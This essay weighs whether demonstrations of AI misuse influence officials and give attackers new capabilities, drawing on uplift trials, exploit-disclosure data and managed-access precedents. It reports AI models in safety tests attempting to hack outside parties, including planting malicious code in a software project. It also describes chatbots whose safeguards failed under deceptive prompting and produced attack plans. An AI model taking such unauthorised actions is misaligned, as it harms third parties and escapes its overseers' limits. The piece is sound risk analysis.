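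So telling officials about research can change what governments do, and the mayors didn't need to be frightened or given a hands-on demonstration. But this policy was unusually easy to adopt. A reminder letter costs little, brings in money, and doesn't require a vote in Congress. The mayors also learned from the research what to do, whereas most demonstrations of AI misuse show a problem without offering a solution, in CivAI's case deliberately.

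If a demonstration made each of 35 attending members 10 percentage points more likely to support a bill, which is a generous assumption, the bill would gain three or four votes out of 435. That could decide a close vote, but it wouldn't help a bill that the Speaker won't bring to the floor. Convincing one committee chair might therefore be worth more than convincing 30 ordinary members. Garbarino, a committee chair, attended a demonstration in April, and what he does with his committee would be better evidence of its effect than what he told reporters.

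Vivalt and Coville (*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, 2023) ran experiments at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They asked officials and others how well they expected development programmes to work, showed them new results, and asked again. The policymakers paid too little attention to how precise the results were, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. They also changed their beliefs more when results were better than expected than when they were worse.

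One striking answer from one model is very imprecise evidence of how dangerous such models are, but because of variance neglect, officials may treat it as much firmer. The Brazilian mayors valued larger studies more, but people can prefer a large study when offered a choice and still make too much of a small one when it is all they have. Officials are unlikely to ask how many attempts failed, so it would help if organisers reported it.

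The preference for good news is harder to apply to AI, because officials disagree about which news is good. In the workshops, good news meant that a programme worked. An alarming AI test result is bad news for the country, but it is useful to a senator planning a hearing and unwelcome to a Speaker who thinks regulation would make America lose its lead. If officials discount unwelcome results, demonstrations will have the least effect on people like that Speaker, who decide whether a bill gets a vote.

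## Do demonstrations give attackers something they lacked?

Nobody appears to have publicly traced an attack to a demonstration of AI misuse. Attackers do use AI, but they seem to find it on their own. The Politico article that the House Homeland Security Committee republished after its April 2026 session mentions two cases. The suspect in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed plans for the attack with ChatGPT, and hackers backed by Beijing tried to use Claude to run a hacking campaign. Both products are so well known that attackers don't need a demonstration to discover them.

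The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Police seldom establish where a fraudster got an idea, and they never catch most fraudsters. There have also been few demonstrations so far. If each of CivAI's first 100 briefings had a 3% chance of leading to an attack, there would still be about a 5% chance of no attacks (0.97¹⁰⁰). So even if no briefing has led to an attack, the risk could still be 1% or 2% per briefing, which would be far too high for a serious attack.

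### Estimating the added harm

Another approach is to estimate the harm from its parts:

added harm = would-be attackers reached × share who lacked the knowledge × share able to act × rise in their chance of success × harm per success.

People "lacked the knowledge" if they didn't already know what the demonstration shows and couldn't easily have found out. Each share is calculated only among the people left after the previous step. Would-be attackers who have never heard of uncensored models are probably less skilled than those who have, so a smaller share of them will be able to act. Shevlane and Dafoe's point about people with intermediate skill follows from the same reasoning.

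The table shows three cases. The numbers are invented, except that the pathogen columns use CivAI's assumption that 0.001% of people would carry out a pathogen attack.

| Invented numbers | Closed briefing, pathogen protocol | Public tool, pathogen protocol | Public tool, voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Would-be attackers among them | 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |
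| Share who lacked the knowledge | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Share able to act | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Rise in chance of success | 10 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| Extra successful attacks | 0.0000005 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Harm per success | $100 billion | $100 billion | $10,000 |
| Added harm | $50,000 | $500 million | $5,000 |

On these numbers, the voice-cloning tool leads to one extra fraud for every two million visitors. It would do more good than harm if it also taught one visitor in a million to hang up on a fraudster who would have taken $10,000.

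The pathogen briefing adds ten times as much expected harm as the voice tool, even though there is almost certainly no would-be attacker in the room. Putting the same protocol on a public website multiplies the briefing's expected harm by 10,000. The briefing's figure is probably too high, because it is based on the assumptions that congressional staff are as likely as anyone else to be terrorists and that they could take the protocol home.

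But the table leaves out press coverage, and holding the briefing in private does little to limit that, though it protects the protocol. Suppose a news story about the briefing reaches a million people and reveals only that a chatbot wrote the protocol. Suppose also that ten readers are would-be attackers, 20% of them didn't know this was possible, 1% of those could act on it, and their chance of success rises by half a percentage point. The added harm is then $10 million (10 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.005 × $100 billion), or 200 times the harm from the briefing.

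These totals are unreliable. If each of the five factors could be three times too high or too low, a total could be off by a factor of 243 (3⁵). The formula is more useful for comparing demonstrations and for working out which facts would change the comparison.

### Who hears about it, and who already knew

The classic example of a warning reaching the wrong people comes from an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. He wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept worrying aloud about how simple they were to make. Al-Qaeda then recruited scientists and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, but it never carried out a biological attack. The warnings seem to have given the group the idea, but it still lacked the ability to act on it. Zawahiri was also arguing for the weapons, so he may have exaggerated how much his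 enemies feared them.

Attention did more damage with DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. In June 2019 the technology site Motherboard published a critical article about it, and so many people visited the app's website that it crashed. The anonymous developer withdrew the app the next day, saying people were too likely to misuse it, but copies kept circulating. Many visitors were presumably just curious. Still, the app required no skill, so anyone who learned of it from the article and wanted to use it could, which was not true of al-Qaeda and anthrax.

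News coverage of uncensored models has much the same effect as coverage of DeepNude did, although DeepNude was a product and not a demonstration. A reader who learns that these models exist can find one with a search engine. Concealing the models' names, as the organisers did in April, slows that reader only slightly.

How much it matters that a demonstration reveals uncensored models exist depends on how many would-be attackers already knew. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NCITE has found that extremists are "increasingly turning" to these models. An extremist who already has one learns nothing from hearing that it exists. But "increasingly" implies that others are still finding out, and the committee gave no figures, so the share who already know is unclear.

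Prior knowledge is much better documented for deepfakes. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,403 British adults and found that awareness was high, but only 8% had ever used a tool to make a deepfake, for any purpose. Most of the other 92% probably knew that it was possible but had no reason to make one.

The share of people who "couldn't easily have found out" is also shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute has built a test of whether AI agents can re-create specialist biology tools whose developers published only part of how they work. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the institute says it expects agents to get better at this, which would weaken the protection developers get from withholding the rest. A demonstrator who leaves out a step faces the same problem, because a viewer can ask a chatbot to fill it in.

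### What happens after someone publishes an exploit

The best data on how attackers respond to publication come from computer security, where companies log billions of attempted attacks. Researchers in this field often publish an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to prove that the flaw is real.

*Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) cites a finding by Bilge and Dumitras that the number of attacks grows about 100,000-fold after a flaw becomes public. This is partly because hardly anyone knows about the flaw beforehand. The increase doesn't show how much the technical details contribute, since the announcement alone tells attackers where to look.

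Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham came closer to isolating the effect of the details in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that researchers had disclosed to everyone at once with those first reported privately. As they explained in LSE Business Review, attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and spread further, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. They infer that full disclosure also makes defenders act faster, so attackers soon give up and move on to other flaws.

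Equal numbers of attacks can do unequal harm, because an attack is much more likely to succeed before the patch than after it, and the alerts don't show which attempts succeeded. The researchers who found the flaws also chose how to disclose them. If they published the worst flaws immediately, for instance, those flaws would have attracted attackers sooner however they were disclosed.

Most published flaws never attract attackers, and most never get a published exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, examined 75,807 flaws and found that about 4% had public exploit code within a year. Where code did appear, it came a median of two days after the flaw was published.

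Exploit code has since become far more common. VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells data on exploits, counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws catalogued in 2025. Its list of flaws that attackers were known to have used included only about 420 from that year, so attackers were known to have used at most about 4% of the flaws with exploits (420 ÷ 10,480). Attackers will use some of the others later, and AI wrote much of the new code, including code that doesn't work. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so those gangs had managed without one.

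Attackers also often exploit flaws before they are publicized. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 23% were attacked on or before the day they were published. Compared with the previous six months, the number of published flaws grew by 45%, but the number of newly exploited ones grew by only 10%. Attackers evidently had more flaws to choose from than they could use, though the gap may narrow because many attacks come months after publication.

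The timing of a release matters more than these totals suggest. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* tracked 473 exploited flaws from 2019 and compared how fast attacks spread with how fast organisations installed patches. Attackers were ahead for about 9 of the first 15 months, and for 12 of the 15 when exploit code came out before the patch. This is the clearest sign that releasing working code before a patch helps attackers, although the data cover only flaws that attackers exploited.

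Exploit code is also useful for predicting attacks. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes a model that estimates the chance of attack for more than 318,000 flaws, and the model's latest version has a better way of recognising published exploit code. Code can predict attacks without causing them, because popular software attracts both researchers and criminals. However, *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites an earlier study which found that code in one large public archive was not by itself a good indicator of real attacks.

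Publishing details seems to bring attacks forward more than it creates new ones, and the defenders' quick response keeps the total down. AI demonstrations usually show that an attack is possible but don't release working code, which should make them safer than publishing an exploit. However, there is no patch for a cloned voice or a pathogen protocol, so if a demonstration did give attackers something new in those areas, they could go on using it.

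### How much AI helps a beginner

An attacker who learns something new may still be no more likely to succeed. Uplift trials test how much difference AI makes. *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee, described uplift as an increase in the number of people capable of an attack. The harm formula can count that increase either as more people able to act or as a better chance of success, but must not count it as both.

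The first trials found little evidence that chatbots would help attackers. In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at the research organisation RAND, reported that teams planning a fictional biological attack did no better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. The models often refused to help, which may have hidden some of what they could do. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* reports a similar trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

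Both trials tested plans and answers, not laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and how to use AI models, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half had the leading models of the time, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

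Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That was too few to learn much about AI's effect on completion, so the researchers combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Starting from 6.6%, that would be a rise of about 2 percentage points, or about 9 at the top of the range.

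The AI group did get further before failing. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished one of the tasks about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell during the study.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, suggests that many AI users in this trial failed at one task because they used the wrong materials, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 60 AI users who ordered materials for the task, 12 succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen the right materials, which made it look as if the main problem was a lack of hand skills that no chatbot can teach. But many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones.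 Only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded, or 41%.

The true figure for laboratory skill could be lower, because the people who chose well may also have been the most capable. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the mid-2025 result probably understates what a beginner could do now. No published trial of the same size has tested newer models in a laboratory.

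Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial's evidence on this is mixed. Five beginners completed the core tasks with only the internet for help, but 71 others didn't, despite having a fully equipped laboratory and no need to hide their work.

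AI makes a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI users also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets where they could be compared. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting risky information from the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), is consistent with that. AI users did slightly better in the pilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

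People with training seem to get real help with planning. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on a virus-related planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In another trial, which the company reported in 2026, experts' average scores rose significantly, from 0.37 to 0.64 out of 1, though the judges found no plan fully workable. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts, the group that most worried the bioweapons specialists who read the chatbots' transcripts.

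Hacking shows a similar pattern to laboratory work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study for Britain's AI Security Institute, tested 157 people, half of them using AI, on three simulated attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills, but most of the estimates could be due to chance. AI helped novices most at the start, which the researchers attribute to a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Half of the AI users met refusals. A person with an uncensored model would avoid these, but would probably have to settle for a less capable model.

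A result that isn't statistically significant does not prove that AI is harmless. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise AI companies' earlier trials for small samples and missing control groups. They want researchers to state in advance how large an effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold improvement, then show that the true effect is smaller. By that standard, the laboratory trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models, since its estimates for the whole sequence and for a typical task both stay well below fivefold. The computer-based trial is not reassuring, because its margin of error extends to almost sevenfold.

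### From AI's uplift to a demonstration's uplift

These trials measure what people gain from having AI. A demonstration normally gives a would-be attacker only a reason to try it, so its contribution is smaller:

rise due to the demonstration = rise in the chance of using AI × rise in the chance of success from using it.

If a demonstration makes a would-be attacker 10 percentage points more likely to use AI, and using AI raises the chance of success by 2 points, the demonstration raises that chance by 0.2 points. It adds almost nothing for somebody who already uses a chatbot every day, because it barely changes how likely they are to use AI.

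One important exception is a demonstration that teaches viewers how to get better results from a model. In the computer-based biology trial, the models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting all the help the models could give. A demonstration that showed viewers how to get that help could add more than the average beginner gained in these trials, and the technique would matter more than the news that a model can help. None of the trials tested this, because everyone in the AI groups got the same introduction or none.

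A study of deepfakes comes closest to testing whether giving people a method helps them. In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) gave students who weren't deepfake experts two hours to make a video of a member of the research team saying a sentence he had never said. In the first session the students chose their own software, and 9 of the 39 (23%) succeeded with both the video and the sound. In a second session the researchers told them which software to use and gave them tutorials, and 17 of the 29 who came back (59%) succeeded.

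Dropouts don't explain the improvement, because the success rate would still have been 44% (17 ÷ 39) if all ten had returned and failed. Practice might explain part of it, because everyone in the second session had already spent two hours on the task. A comparison group that came back without being told what to use would have settled this. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which a fraudster couldn't count on.

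Even so, choosing the right software seems to have been an obstacle, and naming it seems to have helped. Even the successful attempts were unconvincing. Five reviewers judged every video to be fake, and the best voices sounded only vaguely like the target. By early 2024 CivAI's software could clone Krietzberg's voice in about a minute, so a tutorial probably helps a beginner much less today than it did in this study.

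### Which demonstrations add the most

A demonstration that shows only a finished fake photograph, cloned voice or phishing email probably adds almost nothing, since fraudsters already have the software. The risk is greater when a demonstration tells people which tool to use, particularly for a crime that takes no skill. DeepNude, an app for making fake nude images, is an example of this risk. An organiser who names an obscure app to condemn it may bring it more users than its developer could. Victims of sexual deepfakes also cannot protect themselves by hanging up and calling back, as targets of voice-cloning scams can.

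Publishing working exploit code for a software flaw probably leads to earlier attacks, and does the most damage when it happens before the patch is released. A demonstration avoids this problem if it shows a hacking model finding a flaw but doesn't reveal the flaw itself. Anthropic's private demonstration of Mythos presumably gave attackers nothing to use, even after the aide described it to reporters.

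Uncensored models are harder to judge. The members of Congress who typed questions into NCITE's laptops were not going to attack anyone, so nearly all the added risk came from the publicity. That risk was probably small in 2026, because extremists were already finding the models and AI gives beginners only modest help with physical tasks. Both facts could change as free models improve. A person who downloads a model because of a news story this year can switch to a better one next year without needing another demonstration.

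Pathogen protocols are the one case in which a very small chance of helping an attacker could outweigh everything else. A public demonstration that included a working protocol would be indefensible under almost any plausible assumptions. The risk is far smaller in a closed briefing, but the usual reassurance that the audience couldn't follow the instructions applies only to beginners. The experts in Anthropic's trials got substantial help from AI, and a trained biologist who obtained the protocol would need much less help than a congressional aide.

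## Ways to limit what a demonstration gives away, and what they cost

The details that would help an attacker are often the ones an outsider needs to check a demonstrator's claim. When an organiser leaves them out, honest viewers have to take more on trust. The table lists the main precautions in use.

| Precaution | What it withholds, and from whom | What the audience loses |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation-only showing | The whole demonstration, from everyone not invited | Nothing for those in the room, but outsiders can't question it |
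| Concealed model name | Which model to look for, from viewers and news readers | The chance to repeat the test |
| Redacted output | Steps, places or materials, from everyone but chosen checkers | Evidence that the output would work |
| User's own face only | A ready way to fake other people, from all users | Very little |
| Recording instead of a live run | The chance to try new requests, from viewers | Their own questions, and some protection against hand-picked examples |
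| Telling the developer first | The weakness, from everyone else until a fix or deadline | A current example, if the fix comes before the showing |
| Check by an outside expert | The dangerous details, from everyone but the expert | The chance to judge for themselves |

The own-face rule weakens a demonstration less than the other limits do. In the experiments with simulated disasters, people felt closer to a danger when they were in the story, so users may even learn more from a deepfake tool that accepts only their own face than from one that accepts anyone's. A user could presumably get around the rule by holding a classmate's photograph up to the camera, but someone who wants to make a deepfake of a classmate can find other software.

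A recording is probably almost as persuasive as a hands-on demonstration, because control over the story made no measurable difference in the drinking experiment. But it is weaker evidence unless the organisers say how many attempts failed.

Live runs of hacking agents also risk attacks on outside parties. During British government safety tests, models took 19 actions to try to hack outside parties, including an attempt to put malicious code into a free software project, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against hacking. A live demonstration in a hearing room could go wrong in the same way, a risk that playing a recording avoids.

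Restricting the audience suits some material better than others. The cyberattack demonstrations that CivAI reserves for approved organisations cover personalised phishing, cloned voices and the search for flaws in published code. The restriction makes sense for the code search, but fraudsters already have the means for phishing and voice cloning, and it excludes many people who could learn to hang up on a caller imitating a relative. Closed showings also let the organiser avoid hostile questions, though inviting one expert who doubts the claim would address this without giving anything away to attackers.

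### GAO's redactions and the companies' replies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published enough for readers to follow its chatbot tests but not to repeat them. GAO named the four chatbots but called them Platforms A to D when it reported the results. It blacked out parts of one attack timeline, modified a chatbot's image of a drone attack, and printed a simulation of another chatbot's map of targets.

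Although the chatbots are identified only by letter, readers know that every company's safeguards failed, because all four chatbots produced a plan. But readers can't tell which company's product planned which attack, so they can't put pressure on the company that did worst.

Anthropic replied that it took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. But it said it could not verify GAO's findings, as Mascaro reported. Redacting a public report need not cause this problem, because GAO could have left the conversations out of the report and still given each company the ones its own servers had produced. If GAO did that, it is hard to see why Anthropic could not verify the findings.

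Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. That is a fair point about the present risk, but it doesn't contradict what GAO found in the spring. The report came out months after the tests, and AI companies replace their models faster than that. GAO could answer Google by repeating all four tests on current models. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce its plan, so this would take under 48 hours of chatbot time. The investigators wouldn't have to visit the sites again to learn whether the newer models refuse.

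Readers also have to trust GAO that the plans were viable. The investigators asked experts which parts they could safely validate, so they presumably left other parts untested. GAO's most important claim about uplift is that the chatbots turned information that wasn't new into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Publishing the redacted details wouldn't settle that claim. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed a second team planning the same attacks with only a search engine, and it doesn't mention one in its account of its method.

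### The toxic molecules

In one case from chemistry, a finding got a lot of attention even without its details. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against chemical and biological weapons, asked a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had a model that proposes new drug molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. Its researchers had the model look for toxic molecules instead.

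*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that in less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. The molecules included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Many were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

The published article left out the details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more than the researchers had already cut. The journal named its two reviewers, so readers can at least look up who saw the full method, which they can't do with CivAI's unnamed experts.

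The known weapons are the most convincing part of the result, since chemists already know what VX does and nobody has to trust a computer's estimate. The new molecules are much less certain. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough such weapons. Sciencebase expressed doubt in its headline, *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents…but probably not*.

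Publishing the method would have let other chemists repeat the calculation and look for errors, but to find out whether the new molecules were poisonous, someone would still have had to make and test them. So secrecy was only part of the reason outsiders couldn't check the results. It also gave only partial protection, since the researchers said similar software was freely available.

Officials took an interest despite the omissions. Ekins lists contacts with White House offices in the month of publication, a call from the FBI, and invitations from bodies that work on chemical weapons control. Dozens of news outlets and podcasts also covered the story, which spread the idea well beyond the people who could do something about the problem. Ekins now says publishing led to more engagement with the problem, but asks whether the work should have been published at all.

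### Managed access to the protein data

Managed access lets everyone read the general finding but gives the sensitive details only to vetted people. The most developed example began in late 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. They wanted to know whether the redesigned sequences would get past companies that make DNA to order, which screen orders for dangerous sequences. Virtually all of them did, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The biosecurity lead at the National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

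The team followed the custom in computer security and first told the people who could fix the problem. Wittmann told Microsoft Research in a podcast that the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. The team then widened its tests to 72 toxins and viral proteins, and in July 2024 it briefed an industry group that now has more than 40 members. Dangerous biology usually can't be patched, but this problem was in the software that screens DNA orders, which can be.

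Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published their work openly in October 2025, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Peer reviewers had asked for some of the details that the team wanted to withhold, so the team deposited the sensitive material with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, in three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the sequences together with whether the screening caught them, and the code.

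Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Rejected applicants get the reasons and can reply. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the rules also allow for releasing material once the risk has fallen and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running.

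For each piece of data, the team asked whether releasing it would make an attack any easier than public tools already did. Jacob Beal, who worked on the screening software, similarly argued in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that it was useless to withhold information from people who already had it, but that this was no reason to make it easy for others to get. Comparing the data with public tools justified releasing more, and the final article contains a lot of information that an earlier version, from December 2024, left out. IBBIS's Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said in the podcast that specialists had found even the earlier version more convincing than other papers on the subject because it included data.

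But Wittmann said the team spent between a year and a half and nearly two years reaching this compromise on what to publish and how, at least 39 times as long as the patch had taken. By then the AI tools in the study were two years old, and a co-author from a DNA company wanted the work repeated every six months. Later teams should need less time because they can copy the arrangement.

Managed access also limits critics. A scientist who gets the data and finds a mistake may be unable to publish the evidence because of the promise of secrecy. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how AI models handle dangerous medical questions, similarly requires approved users to agree not to reproduce sensitive content in public. The protein data could not prove that the redesigned toxins would work, either. The team judged them by predicting their structures, since producing thousands of possible toxins would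 have been far more dangerous than publishing the code.

CivAI could use the same arrangement for its biology app, whose results Google couldn't verify. A custodian like IBBIS could let Google's biologists and an independent virologist read the same transcripts under the same terms, though they might still disagree about them.

### Where trusted outsiders help and where they fail

An outside checker can confirm that a finding is sound and that the omissions are justified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors read AI companies' unredacted safety documents and confirm that the redactions in the public versions are reasonable. This addresses the suspicion that a company or a campaigner has redacted whatever was embarrassing.

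The main weakness of outside testing is limited access. Testers usually get at most the same access to an AI system as a customer, for a short time, and the developer decides whether they get any. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites Charnock and colleagues, who argue that restricted access makes testers miss more dangers and reduces trust in the results.

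An invented example shows which results lose the most reliability when access is limited. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, a tester with full access would find the ability 90% of the time, and a tester with limited access would find it 50% of the time. Each would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if the model lacks the ability.

| Tester's result | Chance of danger after full access | Chance of danger after limited access |
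|---|---|---|
| Found the ability | 95% | 91% |
| Did not find it | 10% | 34% |

Limited access barely weakens an alarming result but makes a reassuring one much less valuable. This favours demonstrators, who nearly always report finding something. Limited access is a much bigger problem for a company that says outsiders tested its model and found no danger.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that giving testers details of how a company's safeguards work would help them find weaknesses, but would also help attackers if the details leaked.

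Checkers make mistakes too. A government institute, the kind of body that people propose as a trusted third party, ran the British tests that led to hacking attempts. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, Rep. Casar's office published a letter asking why the company's evaluation partner, Irregular, had not detected the incidents. Some checkers can't speak freely or aren't named. David Relman can't say which chatbot alarmed him, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors.

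A written procedure would help with the narrower problem of who decides what to hide. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests a committee with the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside specialist. The committee would record who could misuse the material, how much harm might follow, whether redaction would prevent it, how much to release, and when to review the decision. Others could contest the decision. The procedure can't correct a committee's poor judgment, but an organiser who has to write down a reason will find it harder to conceal a weak result by calling it dangerous.

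Most of these arrangements don't cover uncensored models. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that the White House has been developing a voluntary scheme to test companies' most advanced models before release, but that officials told the companies it would leave out open-weight models. The scheme will therefore miss the kind of model that NCITE showed to Congress.

### Which precautions suit which demonstration

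No one appears to have measured whether any of these precautions has prevented an attack. The evidence is indirect and concerns what attackers already know and what audiences learn.

For deepfakes, there is a good case for using the viewer's own face, or a volunteer's, and for not naming obscure apps. Naming the software seems to have helped the students who tried to make deepfakes, and a warning works just as well without the name. The case for restricting the audience is much weaker, because a public deepfake tool could teach far more people than it could help to commit a crime.

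Phishing is similar. A simulated email to a consenting target teaches fraudsters almost nothing new, so closing the session protects the target's privacy more than it protects the public. A simulation with a fictional target could be open to everyone, but the email would feel less personal. Nobody has compared the two, so it is unclear whether that matters.

Whether to conceal the name of an uncensored model is a matter of judgement. Concealing it hardly slows an attacker who can use a search engine, but it also matters little to a legislator who only needs to know that such models exist. Researchers who want to repeat the test have more need of the name, and the organisers could give it to them privately. Telling the developer first does little good because nobody can recall the copies. Most of the added risk comes from publicity, so a private briefing would reduce it more than concealing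 the name would, but organisers who want new laws also want the publicity.

Withholding details has the strongest support in biology. Experts got substantial help from AI in Anthropic's trials, the possible harm is enormous, and officials paid attention to the toxic molecules without ever seeing the method. Whoever the audience is, the prompt should go to the developer and the protocol to a few named experts. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching the strictness of access to the level of risk, which is sensible, but someone still has to judge where to draw the lines. Dance reported that Kevin Esvelt gave some of his own chatbot transcripts to The New York Times and kept back others that he thought were too dangerous to share, so readers can't tell whether he was right about those.
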